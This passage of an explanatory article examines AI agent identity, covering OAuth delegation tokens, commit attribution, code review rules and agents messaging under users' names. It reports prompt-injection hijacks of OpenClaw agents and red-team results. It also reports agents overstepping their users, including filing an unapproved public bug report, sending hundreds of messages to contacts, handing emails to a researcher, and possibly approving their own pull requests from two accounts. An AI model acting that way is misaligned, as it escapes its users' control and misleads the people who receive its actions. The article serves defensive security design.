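Within a day, Meta removed the setting that made the attack possible. David Singleton of Meta's superintelligence lab called the flaw a local privilege escalation, not a remote exploit, because the attacker first needs a program running on the Mac. Wardle replied that a remote attacker could get a program running by tricking the user into pasting a command. Both points are correct. The precondition makes the attack harder, but the agent extended the malware's reach to the user's phone, which undercuts the argument that malware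 on a computer can already do everything.

### Who is at fault

Meta treated Wardle's finding as a defect, but OpenClaw counts prompt injection as a defect only if the attack also gets past a policy, a login check or a sandbox. Its documentation attributes most failures to cases where "someone messaged the bot and the bot did what they asked," rather than to clever exploits. It advises users to decide first who can talk to the agent, then where the agent can act, and finally to "assume the model can be manipulated" and limit the damage.

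OpenClaw has a reasonable case for not accepting every successful injection as a bug, because doing so would leave it with reports it could never close. Developers can fix a faulty login check, but nobody knows how to fix a model's readiness to act on instructions in the text it reads, and OpenClaw doesn't make the models. Shan and colleagues' scenarios show how much depends on the user's choice of model.

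The definition can still give users a false sense of safety. OpenClaw treats anyone who can modify its configuration on the computer as a trusted operator, so it may well exclude a flaw like Wardle's, in which a local program changed a setting. The survey by Wang and colleagues cites a finding by the company Oasis Security that a malicious web page could hijack a local OpenClaw agent during ordinary browsing. The user can lose the same files whether such a page exploits a software error or gets the model to follow its instructions.

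Critics also object that OpenClaw's defaults don't follow its own advice to limit the damage. Its standard set-up runs commands on the host computer without approval, and by default an agent that isn't in a sandbox can read the sessions of every other agent on the same Gateway. Shan and colleagues say that OpenClaw has no built-in security constraints and relies mainly on the model. *Red-Teaming Agent Execution Contexts* (2026) cites a finding that 63 percent of internet-connected OpenClaw instances lacked authentication. If that is right, many users haven't taken even the first step, though the figure doesn't show whether the cause was the defaults or changes users made.

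That first step wouldn't protect Maya in any case, because a list of people who may message her agent doesn't control who writes the bug reports, emails and web pages it reads. She has to limit what the agent can do instead, with a sandbox, narrower credentials or an approval rule. Under OpenClaw's defaults, she has to set these up herself.

The *AutoRedClaw* results weaken the claim that a harness can do little about prompt injection. With the same model, ZeroClaw let through less than a third as many planting attacks as OpenClaw and completed almost as many tasks. The case selection exaggerates that gap but probably doesn't account for all of it. OpenClaw's premise that the model will sometimes obey the wrong person is also a reason to ship the agent with narrow access and let users widen it. Narrow access would be a drawback for people who want an agent that works overnight from the first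 day, a capability that is much of what attracted them to OpenClaw.

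## Acting as the user and acting on the user's behalf

If a hostile bug report takes over Maya's agent, she will want the code server to block the agent but not her. The server can't do this while the agent pushes with her key, because every request appears to come from Maya.

*OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (RFC 8693), an internet standard by Jones, Nadalin and colleagues published by the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), distinguishes impersonation from delegation. In impersonation, program A receives user B's rights within some context and is "indistinguishable from B in that context". In delegation, A keeps its own identity, and the service can tell that A is using some of B's rights as B's representative.

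An agent impersonates Maya in this sense if the server identifies only Maya as the user, even without deceit or broad access. Maya may have set up the access herself, with a token that lets the agent push to one project for ten minutes.

### Two tokens for Maya's push

Services that use OAuth often issue tokens in a format called JSON Web Token (JWT), a short list of statements, or "claims", that the issuer signs. An impersonation token for Maya's push might contain these claims:

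```
{
  "iss": "https://login.example.com",
  "aud": "https://code.example.com",
  "sub": "maya@example.com",
  "scope": "push",
  "exp": 1796439600
}
```

Here "iss" is the authorization server, which issues tokens, and "aud" is the code server that should accept this one. The subject, "sub", is the person whose rights the token carries. "scope" is what the token allows, and "exp" is when it expires, in seconds since the start of 1970. A delegation token has one more claim, "act", for the actor:

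```
{
  "iss": "https://login.example.com",
  "aud": "https://code.example.com",
  "sub": "maya@example.com",
  "scope": "push",
  "exp": 1796439600,
  "act": { "sub": "maya-laptop-agent" }
}
```

With the parts that Jones and colleagues define, the agent could get the second token like this:

1. Before going to bed, Maya logs in at the authorization server and agrees that her agent may push for her. The server issues a token about Maya with a "may_act" claim, which contains the agent's identifier.
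2. At 02:00 the harness sends the authorization server that token, along with another that identifies the agent.
3. The authorization server checks both tokens, confirms that this is the agent in "may_act", and issues the combined token.
4. The harness sends the combined token with the push.

If the harness sends only Maya's token in step 2, the result can only be impersonation, because the authorization server has no actor to add. Even if the harness also sends the agent's token, the authorization server's policy determines whether the new token names the agent as the actor.

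With the first token, the code server can check Maya's rights and the token's own limits. With the second, it can also apply rules to the agent. It could let Maya push to the main version but restrict her agent to separate branches, or refuse any agent's request to delete a project. Its log could show that the agent pushed at 02:00 and Maya at 09:00. If the agent started following a stranger's instructions, the server could block it while Maya stayed logged in. Maya could also block only the agent by giving it a separate impersonation token and canceling that one, but the log would still list the agent's pushes as hers.

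These benefits depend on the code server having rules for "act" and on the agent having no other way to access the server. If the server restricts pushes less when they lack an "act" claim, an attacker who controls the agent has a good reason to use Maya's SSH key instead.

Blocking the agent may also take time. Some servers check a JWT's signature and expiry without asking the authorization server whether the token is still valid, so a canceled token can keep working until it expires. Canceling the token from step 1 doesn't automatically cancel the one the agent got in exchange for it.

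An agent may pass part of its work to a second agent. The token can record this by nesting one "act" claim inside another, with the latest actor outermost. However, the standard requires the code server to ignore earlier actors when it decides on access. A server that had blocked Maya's agent therefore couldn't reject a second agent just because Maya's agent had recruited it. The authorization server would have to stop the second agent by refusing to issue the token. Prasad, Krishnan and colleagues (2026), in *Cryptographically Verifiable Actor Chains for OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange*, add that the standard has no common rules for preserving and validating such a chain.

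Neither token shows whether Maya would have wanted this particular push. Ibrahim and Li (2026) point out in *Overlaying Governance* that a token's contents are fixed once a server issues it, while an agent can come up with actions nobody listed in advance. They propose checking the delegation's conditions at every request instead, for example that an agent may read an employee's mail only inside the company network. They have tested this approach on large synthetic sets of permissions.

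### An account of the agent's own

Maya could instead give the agent its own account. The agent would then be the subject of its own token, and the project's owner would have to invite it to the project, just as they would a new colleague. Programmers already know this arrangement from bots that commit code under their own names.

Companies such as Microsoft and Okta have begun to offer identity systems built for agents, according to *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (South, 2025), a paper for the OpenID Foundation, which maintains OpenID Connect. An administrator can use these systems to approve and audit an agent much as they would an employee. *Workload Authorization Grant* (Carleton, 2026), a proposal from an Anthropic employee, covers platforms that host many agents for each customer. Each agent would obtain its own tokens and have a permanent identifier that the platform never gives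 to another agent.

The table compares the three arrangements for Maya's push.

| | Impersonation | Delegation | The agent's own account |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access | Up to everything Maya's account can do | Part of Maya's access, with extra limits for the agent if the server has them | Whatever the project's owner grants, which may be less or more than Maya has |
| Revocation | Canceling a shared credential cuts Maya off too | The server can block the agent alone | The owner can remove the agent's account alone |
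| Server's log | Maya | Maya and the agent | The agent |
| What colleagues see | Maya | Depends on what the server displays | The agent's account name |
| If Maya leaves the team | The agent's access ends with hers | The agent's access ends with hers, once its tokens expire | The agent keeps its access until someone removes it |

Giving the agent a separate account is often the easiest alternative to having it impersonate the user, because the server needs no special support for agents. A separate account also suits an agent that works for a whole team, since South found no popular protocol for agents that serve several people at once. But the agent's name in the log is of little use unless someone recorded whose agent it was.

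Delegation suits the overnight fix better because the agent needs permission to push only for as long as Maya has it, and her colleagues would want to know both who assigned the task and what carried it out.

### Standards and drafts

South's paper recommends replacing impersonation with delegation. It says current OAuth methods are adequate when one organization controls the agent, the tools and the login service, and the user is present. They are weaker when an agent works across organizations or acts long after the user's instruction, as Maya's does.

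South recommends a protocol called Client-Initiated Backchannel Authentication for approvals that the user didn't give in advance. The authorization server sends a request to the user's phone, and the agent can do other work while it waits. Maya's agent could finish the fix and leave the request for her to approve at breakfast, but it couldn't get her answer at 02:00.

South calls revocation a largely unsolved problem, especially for tokens that one agent can narrow and pass to another without contacting the issuer. One remedy is to limit how many operations a token allows as well as how long it lasts. With a token that allows a single push, a hijacked agent could make only one bad push, however late Maya found out.

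The paper's example of a delegation protocol, *OAuth 2.0 Extension* (Thilina and Dissanayaka, 2025), proposed that an application identify the specific agent when it asks for the user's consent, and that the agent prove its identity before receiving a token. It was an Internet-Draft, a proposal that anyone can submit to the IETF, and it expired in February 2026. Internet-Drafts expire after six months unless their authors renew or replace them.

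A more successful draft, *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization* (Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues, 2026), combines existing standards instead of inventing a protocol. Employees of OpenAI, Amazon's cloud division and Okta helped write it. It puts the user in "sub" and the agent in "client_id", the claim that OAuth already uses for the application. Every agent has exactly one identifier and, preferably, short-lived credentials, which the language model itself must never be able to access. The draft calls permanent API keys, which many local agents use, an "antipattern".

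Kasselman and colleagues also say that a user's approval in the agent's interface isn't enough to authorize access. The agent has to turn it into a grant from the authorization server. Under the draft, if Maya had saved an "always allow" for "git push", the agent would still need a grant that the code server could check.

By September, WIMSE, an IETF group that works on identities for running software, had adopted the draft and replaced it with its own version, according to the status page for Kasselman and colleagues' draft. Adoption makes it the group's working document, not a finished standard. IDPro's *Assembly Required*, which comes from the draft's own side, argues that the field has an "assembly gap" rather than a lack of standards. Yaron Sheffer supported adoption but thought the draft read like a "shopping list of standards" and left the relation between its parts unclear, according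 to IETF minutes (2026). Some of those parts are also unfinished. API Evangelist notes that none of WIMSE's own documents has become a published standard, although SPIFFE, the older system they build on, already works.

Both "client_id" and "act" have drawbacks. A "client_id" may identify only a product, so the copies of an agent on Maya's laptop and her colleague's could share one. South regards the identifiers that many agents get by automatic registration as weak because anyone can register without proving who they are. McGuinness (2026), in *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation*, objects that "act" has no consistent form across different kinds of token and proposes one.

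The IETF's *Minutes interim-2026-oauth-03* (2026) show how unsettled the field is. At the OAuth working group's 1 June meeting, George Fletcher reported 32 drafts on agents and delegation in six months. He had used Claude to find and evaluate them because there were too many for one person to read. He asked how many were in use and how many were AI-generated, and argued that "sub" and "act" alone were too limited to represent agents. Dick Hardt thought OAuth was the wrong foundation and said a new protocol, AAuth, already had three deployments. Kasselman expected some of the longer-term changes to take nearly a decade.

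The group's new charter covers authorization for automated agents that work on behalf of users. The IETF's leadership proposed the charter on 21 May and has since approved it. However, none of the three dated milestones in the IETF's *WG Review* (2026) is a specification for agents.

NIST is at an earlier stage. In February, it published a draft concept paper, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026), which outlines a possible project and asks for comments. It received more than 600 formal comments, according to the description of a November talk, *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026). The questions concern how organizations should control agents that can access enterprise systems, a setting very different from Maya's laptop, according to Biometric Update's *NIST concept paper explores identity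 and authorization controls for AI agents*.

### Signed credentials that tie an agent to its owner

An "act" claim is only as reliable as the evidence that the program presenting it is the agent it identifies. On Maya's laptop, any program that copies the agent's key could pose as the agent. *Binding Agent ID* (Lin, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) makes this criticism of key-based systems in general. A key proves that someone has it, but not who is operating the agent or what code the agent is running.

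The proposed system, BAID, has three parts. The agent checks its operator's face or another biometric feature against a stored template. A public blockchain records which agent belongs to which verified person. When the agent deals with another party, it supplies a zero-knowledge proof, which shows cryptographically that it is running the registered program without revealing the underlying data. The agent also presents a signed credential that states what its owner has permitted.

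Lin and colleagues built a prototype and report that another party can check a proof within milliseconds. A biometric check works better for a task that someone starts by hand than for one that a timer starts at 02:00, when the user is not there for a face scan. Proof of the code also does little against prompt injection, because an agent that follows instructions in a stranger's bug report is still running the program that Maya registered.

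Google's Agent Payments Protocol, which South described as new in October 2025, ties a purchase to the user's instruction. According to South, the user signs an "Intent Mandate" containing the instruction, then a "Cart Mandate" approving the particular purchase. If the user has authorized the purchase in advance, the agent can produce the Cart Mandate itself, but only when the purchase exactly meets the conditions in the Intent Mandate. A shop would then have signed evidence of what the user asked for, which an "act" claim doesn't provide. For an unattended purchase, though, the user has signed only the general instruction, so the value of that evidence depends on how precisely the instruction was worded.

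### Why personal agents still impersonate their users

Most of this work suits companies better than individuals. A company has administrators who can register an agent, and often a single login service that its other software trusts. One method in the draft by Kasselman and colleagues relies on such a service to carry a user's identity from one application to another. Maya's gym, bank and favorite restaurant share no administrator who could register her agent with all three.

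Most consumer accounts also have only one role, the owner. If a booking app has no setting that lets an agent reserve a table but not change the saved card, Maya has to share the whole account or none of it. The main exception is services that offer OAuth connections, where she can approve limited permissions.

Even then, a local agent might not use the connection. Maya's browser is already logged in, and the website may let her do more than the connection allows. South notes that agents that operate a browser bypass the permission checks that services have built for programs, so a service that adds a role for agents still can't count on agents to use it.

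An agent that identifies itself may also be less likely to complete its task than one that doesn't. Many websites block automated visitors to stop scraping and abuse, and this can also block agents doing legitimate tasks. Resy deactivated the account of one Instinct user, and disputes over agents using customers' accounts have reached the courts. A user who mainly wants a restaurant reservation has little reason to choose an agent that identifies itself.

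Web Bot Auth, another IETF proposal, is meant to make it worthwhile for agents to identify themselves. The agent signs its web requests so that a website can recognize it from any network address. By October 2025 the proposal had support from Cloudflare and Vercel, which many websites use for security or hosting, and from Browserbase, which runs browsers for agents. The signature identifies the company or platform behind the agent but doesn't prove that Maya has given the agent permission to use her account, so a service would also need a delegation token.

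### Objections to labeling agents

If Maya's agent uses the same identifier at the code server, a bookshop and a clinic, the three can combine their records of her. South acknowledges this conflict between accountability and privacy, and suggests cryptographic proofs that reveal only one fact, such as permission to see a medical record. These are hard to fit into existing identity systems. A simpler remedy is to give the agent a different identifier at each service. Where Maya is logged in, the service already knows who she is, so the identifier would reveal only that she uses an agent and when, which some employers would want to know.

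Another objection is that labels give platforms more power to choose whose agents may enter. South raises the possibility of a two-tier web, in which only recognized agents get access. A shop that sells its own agent could refuse everyone else's. Maya might also struggle to get her local agent recognized if it is an open-source program she has modified, with no large company to vouch for it.

Supporters of signed requests can reply that websites already block whatever looks like a bot, so a signature at least gives honest agents a way to identify themselves. With an open standard, small developers could sign their agents' requests too. This could reduce accidental blocking, but no technical standard can make a shop accept an agent it wants to keep out. Preventing deliberate blocking would take competition or regulation.

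A label also doesn't prove that an agent will behave well, only where a request came from. The Box Commons' *Comment on NCCoE AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (2026), a response to NIST's paper, argues that an agent's identity is incomplete without verified evidence of safe behavior, and proposes requiring a safety certificate before agents act in sensitive settings. The concern is reasonable, since one of the OpenClaw agents in *Agents of Chaos* had its own email account and still gave a researcher emails that had nothing to do with him.

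A certificate would be hard to rely on, however, because the same model can resist nearly every attack in one test and give in to most of them in another. Labels are useful even without such a guarantee. If Maya's agent makes a bad push, the server can use the label to block that agent and find its other pushes, while Maya logs in as usual to repair the damage.

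## What a code commit records about who made it

Programmers usually look in the project's Git history, not the server's log, to find out where a change came from. Poehnelt explains in *Agent Identity for Git Commits* that coding agents commit under their user's Git identity unless someone sets them up differently. The fix from 02:00 therefore has Maya's name on it.

### The parts of a commit

A commit contains a snapshot of the project's files, a message, and a few lines about who made it. The table lists the parts that relate to identity, plus the account that pushed the commit, which the server records separately.

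| Record | Who sets it | Who checks it | What it proves alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Author | Git, from settings that any program under Maya's account can change | Nobody, by default | Nothing |
| Committer | Git, from the same kind of settings | Nobody, unless the commit has a signature | Nothing |
| Signature | Git, with a private key | GitHub, or anyone with the public key | Someone or something used that key on these exact contents |
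| Trailers | Whoever writes the message, including a model | Nobody, unless the project runs its own check | Nothing |
| Pushing account | The server, from the credential | The server | The push used that account's credential |

A commit names an author, who is supposed to be whoever wrote the change, and a committer, who is supposed to be whoever added it to the history. They differ when, for example, a maintainer applies a patch that a contributor sent by email. Each field contains a name and an email address, both entered as free text. GitHub matches the address to an account, so a commit made with someone else's address can appear under that person's name. The developer blog safnet (2025) demonstrated this by copying the identity of GitHub's Copilot agent into a commit that a human had made. The commit looked like Copilot's work, except that it had no green "Verified" badge.

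GitHub shows the "Verified" badge when a commit has a valid cryptographic signature from a key registered to the committer's account. The signature covers the files, the names and the message, so changing any of them afterwards invalidates it. It doesn't prove that the names are accurate or that a person wrote or read the change. If Maya has set Git to sign every commit and her key is unlocked, Git signs the agent's commit at 02:00 and GitHub marks it "Verified".

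A missing signature badge is also weak evidence of who made a commit. In November 2025, GitHub's *Configure Copilot coding agent as a bypass actor for rulesets* stated that the Copilot agent couldn't sign commits. In projects that required signatures, GitHub disabled the agent unless an administrator exempted it. Tenki, a cloud vendor, says the agent now signs its commits, and warns teams against requiring signatures without also requiring review.

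Trailers are lines at the end of the commit message, such as "Co-authored-by" followed by a name and address. Agents often write the whole message, as *Promises, Perils, and (Timely) Heuristics for Mining Coding Agent Activity* (2026) observes, so the model may write the trailer too. "Signed-off-by" is also plain text, not a cryptographic signature, and contributors use it to certify that they have the right to submit the code.

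The account that pushed a commit is better evidence of who made it than any name in the commit, but people who download the project get the commits without a record of which account pushed them. That account also may not belong to the author, because programmers routinely push commits that their colleagues wrote.

### One fix, three identities

With Maya's identity and no label, Git would display the overnight commit like this:

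```
Author: Maya <maya@example.com>
Commit: Maya <maya@example.com>

    Fix date handling in invoice test
```

With her identity and a trailer, it would have one more line:

```
Author: Maya <maya@example.com>
Commit: Maya <maya@example.com>

    Fix date handling in invoice test

    Co-Authored-By: Claude Fable 5.2 <noreply@anthropic.com>
```

With a separate bot identity, her name disappears:

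```
Author: maya-agent <maya+agent@example.com>
Commit: maya-agent <maya+agent@example.com>

    Fix date handling in invoice test
```

Colleagues can see from the trailer that a model was involved, but the commit still lists Maya as the main author of a change made while she slept. Using the bot identity records more accurately who wrote the code, but it omits who asked for it unless the account's name shows this or Maya has the agent add a trailer naming her.

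To produce the bot identity, Maya creates a second GitHub account, registers a new SSH key with it and gives it access to the project. She then sets five environment variables for the agent, adapted here from Poehnelt's instructions:

```
GIT_AUTHOR_NAME="maya-agent"
GIT_AUTHOR_EMAIL="maya+agent@example.com"
GIT_COMMITTER_NAME="maya-agent"
GIT_COMMITTER_EMAIL="maya+agent@example.com"
GIT_SSH_COMMAND="ssh -i ~/.ssh/agent_key -o IdentitiesOnly=yes"
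```

The first four change only the text in the commit. If Maya uses only those, the history names the bot, but GitHub still receives the push from her account. The last one makes Git use the bot's key and keeps SSH from offering her other keys. If Git connects to the project through a web address, it needs a token for the bot account instead of a key. If the project requires signatures, the bot also needs its own signing key.

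Poehnelt puts these values in a file of rules that the agent reads, so they work only if the model follows the rules. The harness can instead supply them to every command. *Be Honest When Claude Code Writes Your Software* (Tietze, 2025) gives the name and email settings for Claude Code, which go in the "env" part of its settings file, and *Identify Codex CLI Git Commits for an Audit Trail* (Tietze, 2026) does the same for Codex. Some users would rather keep their own identity and add a trailer. For them, Coder, whose product Shux runs coding agents, suggests either asking the agent to write the trailer or installing a Git hook, a small script that Git runs at each commit. Coder recommends the hook to anyone who wants the label guaranteed.

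Giving an agent its own account also identifies it in actions that commit trailers can't label, such as filing a bug report. In *AI Agent Filed an Issue As Me*, Balić describes leaving Codex to work overnight on a fault in device software. The agent got stuck and filed a public bug report with another project under his GitHub account. The report was good, but Balić hadn't approved it, and the project's maintainer learned that an agent had written it only when Balić told him.

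### What the agents do by default

According to VelvetShark, Claude Code adds a co-author trailer naming the model, and the setting "attribution": false removes it. *Agent or Human?* (Horikawa, Li and colleagues, 2026) points out that users can also replace the trailer with any text. Cursor, another coding tool, lets users and administrators turn its trailer off. Microsoft's Visual Studio Code editor changed its default for crediting Copilot in three consecutive releases.

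Codex adds a trailer only if the codex_git_commit feature is on, according to OpenAI's *Sample Configuration*. *Who Finishes the Job?* (2026), a study of agents' pull requests (proposed sets of changes that others can review), found that Codex's commits appear under the developer's own GitHub login and that fewer than 2 percent carry any marker. So with the usual settings and the same instruction, Maya's history would probably show that an agent made the overnight fix if she used Claude Code, but not if she used Codex.

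### How many agent commits carry a label

The share is hard to measure because researchers normally find agents' commits by looking for the labels. _Long-horizon autoformalization of a core theorem underlying MIP* = RE_ (2026) describes a project where the share is known. Language models produced all of its 2,778 commits, which put a mathematical proof into a form that a computer can check. Of these, 464 came from accounts named after agents and another 324 had an agent in a co-author trailer. The other 1,990, or 72 percent, look like human work because, early on, the agents ran in developers' own terminals and inherited the Git credentials they found there. One project can't establish a general rate, but Maya's set-up is the same.

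Horikawa and colleagues collected 7.8 million commits from 1,226 established open-source projects. Between June 2025 and August 2026, about 6 percent of the commits had a label from one of five agents. The researchers treat this figure as a lower bound. They left out Codex because their rules couldn't recognize it. The projects aren't a random sample of open-source software, since each had already received at least one pull request from an agent.

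### Detecting the rest

Horikawa and colleagues also removed the labels and tested whether software could still identify the agents' commits. The best detector on the full test set, which analyzes the words in the message and the code, scored an AUC of 0.859, where random guessing would score 0.5. Given one agent commit and one human commit at random, it would rate the agent's as more likely to come from an agent about 86 percent of the time.

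The detector is less useful than it sounds because agent commits are a small minority. In 1,000 commits, about 59 would be from agents. The detector would flag about 88 commits, 29 by agents and 59 by people, and would miss the other 30 agent commits. About two thirds of the flags would be wrong. The true share may be somewhat lower, because the study counted every commit without a recognized label as human, and some of the apparent false alarms may be unlabeled work by Codex or another agent.

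Most of the evidence was the length of messages and the size of commits. In a typical project, the median message from Claude Code had 73 words and the median human message had 10. When the researchers compared only commits of similar size from the same project, programming language and month, the detector's score for Claude Code fell from 0.86 to 0.60. A user could probably remove much of the evidence by telling the agent to write short messages and make small commits. When trained only on other agents, the detector scored 0.524 on Claude Code, little better than chance.

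Human judgment can be just as inconclusive. Horikawa and colleagues describe an open-source media player whose maintainer closed a pull request as probably AI-generated. The pull request changed 95 files and had no agent label, and the contributor reported using AI only for autocompletion. More than 240 people endorsed the maintainer's comment, but no one could tell from the commits who was right.

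### Projects with rules

Early in 2026, the *AI Coding Assistants* document for the Linux kernel, the core of the Linux operating system, told contributors to add an "Assisted-by" trailer naming the agent and the model version. In July, Brauner (2026), in *[PATCH] coding-assistants*, shortened this to "Assisted-by: LLM", arguing that model names were free advertising. During the discussion of the change, the documentation maintainer Jonathan Corbet mentioned that at least one maintainer was deleting the trailers before applying patches.

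On 8 October the Linux kernel's annual Maintainers Summit agreed to drop the tag for AI-assisted changes. Linux Stans' *Linux Kernel Quits Making Devs Admit AI Use. Linus Explains* (2026) reports that only 1,884 of the 18,533 changes in the latest development cycle (about 10 percent) had carried it. One maintainer guessed that 90 percent of contributors use language models. The two figures don't give a compliance rate, because the guess is about contributors rather than changes, but few at the summit seem to have doubted that most AI-assisted work went unlabeled. Some contributors had never read the rule, and others feared a backlash.

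Laurent Pinchart, a kernel developer, objected that people learn from a rule what a project expects, even if some of them cheat. Linus Torvalds, who leads the project, replied that he expects contributors to understand their code, whatever tools they use. He is right that a tag can't show whether they do, but he assumes the contributor has looked at the code. When an agent runs unattended, it may be that nobody has. Attendees at the summit suggested that contributors use a patch's cover letter to explain how they made it.

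The current version of the Linux kernel's *AI Coding Assistants* still forbids agents to add "Signed-off-by", because only a human can legally certify a contribution's origin. The human who submits the code must review all of it and take full responsibility. In the procedure for fixing bugs, the assistant "must never send anything itself." If Maya's project followed these rules, her agent could commit the fix on her laptop, but she would have to read it before signing off and sending it herself. Git would not enforce this, because its option to add the sign-off line automatically works the same way for an agent.

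Kubernetes, a widely used system for running software on many computers, forbids the co-author trailer that Claude Code adds by default. Kubernetes' *[ANNOUNCEMENT] Updates to the AI usage policy* explains that every co-author must sign a contributor license agreement, which an AI can't do. The project now checks co-authors as well as authors, and a failed check warns reviewers that the pull request isn't ready to merge, according to Kubernetes' *Open source maintainership in the age of AI* (2026). Contributors must instead disclose AI use in the pull request's description, which reviewers will see but which stays on GitHub when the code is copied elsewhere.

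Other projects restrict the agents themselves. Rook, a data-storage project, doesn't accept issues or pull requests from fully or nearly autonomous bots, and its maintainers reject a contribution if they have reasonable cause to believe that no human oversaw it. NetBSD, an operating system, bans AI-generated code, according to Hackaday's *New Linux Kernel Rules Put The Onus On Humans* (2026). Because detectors perform poorly, such rules mostly affect people who are willing to be honest. They still let maintainers refuse a contribution without arguing about its quality.

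### Two accounts, one reviewer

Many teams don't let a change into the main version until someone other than its author has approved it. GitHub enforces this by comparing accounts. If Maya's agent opens a pull request from her account, GitHub records her as the author even though the agent wrote the code. It doesn't let her approve the pull request, so a colleague still has to review the change.

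If the agent opens the same pull request from its own account, Maya can approve it. The author and approver are then different GitHub accounts, which satisfies the rule. But accurately recording the agent as the author has weakened the check, because the same person has both requested the change and approved it.

Maya could reply that she really did review code she hadn't written, which is more than many rushed colleagues do. Her review would catch some of the agent's mistakes, but not a mistake in what she asked for. It also doesn't protect the team if she can't be trusted or if somebody has stolen her account.

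GitHub closed this gap for its own agent. According to GitHub's *Review output from Copilot*, people who ask Copilot for a pull request can approve it, but their approval doesn't count toward the required number, so someone else must approve it too. This rule works because GitHub knows who gave Copilot the task. It doesn't know who gives tasks to an agent that uses an ordinary account, like the one Maya created. Poehnelt notes that a separate account makes different review rules for bots possible, but Maya's team has to write those rules itself, for example by requiring two human approvals for anything the bot proposes.

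A local agent may be able to use Maya's GitHub session as well as the bot's key. It could then open a pull request from one account and approve it from the other while she sleeps. To prevent this, Maya has to keep her own GitHub credentials where the agent can't use them.

The approver may also be a model. Since September, Copilot's code review can submit an approval that counts toward the required number, according to GitHub's *Copilot code review can now approve pull requests* (2026). The option is off by default, and new commits cancel the approval. The Linux kernel project runs several models on each patch to filter out invented problems, but a human still has to sign off, according to Hackaday's *Linux Kernel Drops AI Tag Requirement, Uses Meta AI For Code Reviews* (2026). In a project that requires one approval and accepts Copilot's, Maya's agent could propose a change at 02:00 and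 have it approved before anyone was awake. If her agent has its own account, requiring two approvals might not bring in a second person, because Copilot could give one and Maya the other.

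## Who is speaking in a message the agent sends

After the overnight fix, Maya's agent writes to her colleague Daniel, "Fixed the invoice test, all good now." The message reaches him at 02:10 under Maya's name and photo, in the chat they have used for years. A Git commit has separate fields for author and committer, but a chat message usually shows only one name, from which Daniel infers who wrote the message and who fixed the test.

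A message sent under a person's name involves four roles. The composer chooses the words, and the sender decides whether and when the message goes out. The account holder owns the account that carries it. The speaker is the person whose word the recipient takes the message to be. *Footing* (1979), an essay by the sociologist Erving Goffman, divides talk similarly, between the animator who utters the words, the author who selects them and the principal whose position they express. Online messages add the account holder, the only one of the four roles that the service checks.

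When Maya types a message herself, she has all four roles, so Daniel is normally right to infer from her account that she has the other three. The table shows who has each role in other messages.

| Message | Composer | Sender | Account | Whose word the recipient takes it to be |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maya types and sends it | Maya | Maya | Maya's | Maya's |
| The agent drafts it, Maya reads and sends it | The agent | Maya | Maya's | Maya's |
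| The agent writes and sends it from her account | The agent | The agent | Maya's | Maya's |
| The agent writes and sends it from its own account | The agent | The agent | The agent's | The agent's, or Maya's through her agent |
| Out-of-office reply | Maya, days earlier | The mail server | Maya's | Maya's, as a notice to everyone |
| Letter a secretary signs for an employer | The secretary or the employer | The secretary | The office's | The employer's |

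Daniel can see only the account. For him, the first three messages look the same.

### Bot accounts and linked accounts

On Telegram, a bot is a separate type of account. A developer requests one from BotFather, Telegram's tool for managing bots, and receives a token that the program uses to log in. Other users see the label "bot" beside its name, and it can't start a conversation with someone who hasn't contacted it first, according to Telegram's *Bots*.

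According to OpenClaw's *WhatsApp*, OpenClaw instead connects through WhatsApp Web, which lets people use their WhatsApp account from a computer. The user scans a QR code with a phone, and the agent becomes another device linked to that number. If the number is Maya's own, people who hear from the agent see her name and photo. For iMessage, OpenClaw works through a Mac signed in to Apple's Messages app, according to OpenClaw's *iMessage*. An agent with access to Maya's mailbox likewise sends email from her address.

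A linked agent can also make it look as if a person is at the keyboard. By default, OpenClaw sends WhatsApp read receipts for the messages it accepts, and it can show "typing" while the model works. If Daniel replies at 02:11, WhatsApp may show him that Maya has read his message and is typing, although the agent is triggering both signals.

OpenClaw's *Personal assistant setup* recommends a second phone with its own number for the assistant, and warns that if users link their personal WhatsApp, every message to them becomes "agent input". For iMessage, OpenClaw similarly describes giving the agent its own Apple ID and Mac user. Users who link a personal number anyway can choose a mode in which the agent takes instructions from their chat with themselves. In this mode, the agent's replies carry a prefix that identifies it, unless the user has set a different one. OpenClaw lists the prefix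 among its safeguards for self-chats, presumably because users would otherwise confuse the agent's replies with their own notes. The list of permitted senders controls who can message the agent, but doesn't stop it from posting to groups.

Telegram also has options that fall between a bot account and a linked one. In inline mode, a bot finds content such as a GIF, and the user taps to send it. In guest mode, a user mentions a bot in a chat and the bot replies as itself. Since 7 May, every user has also been able to connect a bot that answers messages on their behalf, as Telegram's *Guest AI Bots, Bot-to-Bot Chats, Chat Automation, Custom AI Styles* announced. The user chooses which chats the bot can enter, and it can reply only in those where the other person has written in the past 24 hours.

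When a connected bot sends a message, Telegram's records show the delegation, but the recipient may not see it. According to Telegram's *Connected business bots*, each message has a flag recording that it came through such a connection, along with the bot's identifier. *Telegram Business Account Support* (Su, 2026) advertises an assistant from the company Chat Data by saying that customers see the owner's name and avatar, with "no bot label". The assistant pauses for 30 minutes when the owner types a reply, so a customer may talk to the program, then the owner, then the program again in one conversation, with no visible change.

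### Chris Boyd's 500 messages

Chris Boyd, a software engineer in North Carolina, set up OpenClaw in late January. At first it sent him a news digest at 5:30 each morning. After he gave it access to iMessage, it sent him and his wife more than 500 messages and spammed random contacts, according to a Bloomberg story that The Star ran as *OpenClaw user says AI went rogue, highlighting risks of agents*.

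Boyd called OpenClaw "dangerous" and wrote his own security patches. Its creator, Steinberger, replied that it was unfinished and meant for technically skilled people who understand the risks. He blamed security breaches mainly on users who don't read the guidelines. The report doesn't explain what set off the flood of messages or what they contained, so readers can't tell whether Boyd's settings or OpenClaw's code was at fault.

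The contacts hadn't installed anything and had no guidelines to read. Boyd's wife probably realized from the number of messages that he hadn't typed them. A contact who received only one or two had much less reason to doubt that Boyd was writing. If an agent sends one plausible message a night, its recipients can't tell from the volume that a person didn't write it.

### Dating profiles

Jack Luo, a 21-year-old student in California, told his OpenClaw agent to join platforms including Moltbook, a social network for agents. The agent then created a profile for him on MoltMatch, a site where agents look for partners for their users, and began screening potential dates. The Star's *Hot bots* (2026) reports that Luo told the news agency AFP he was looking for love, but that the profile "doesn't really show who I actually am".

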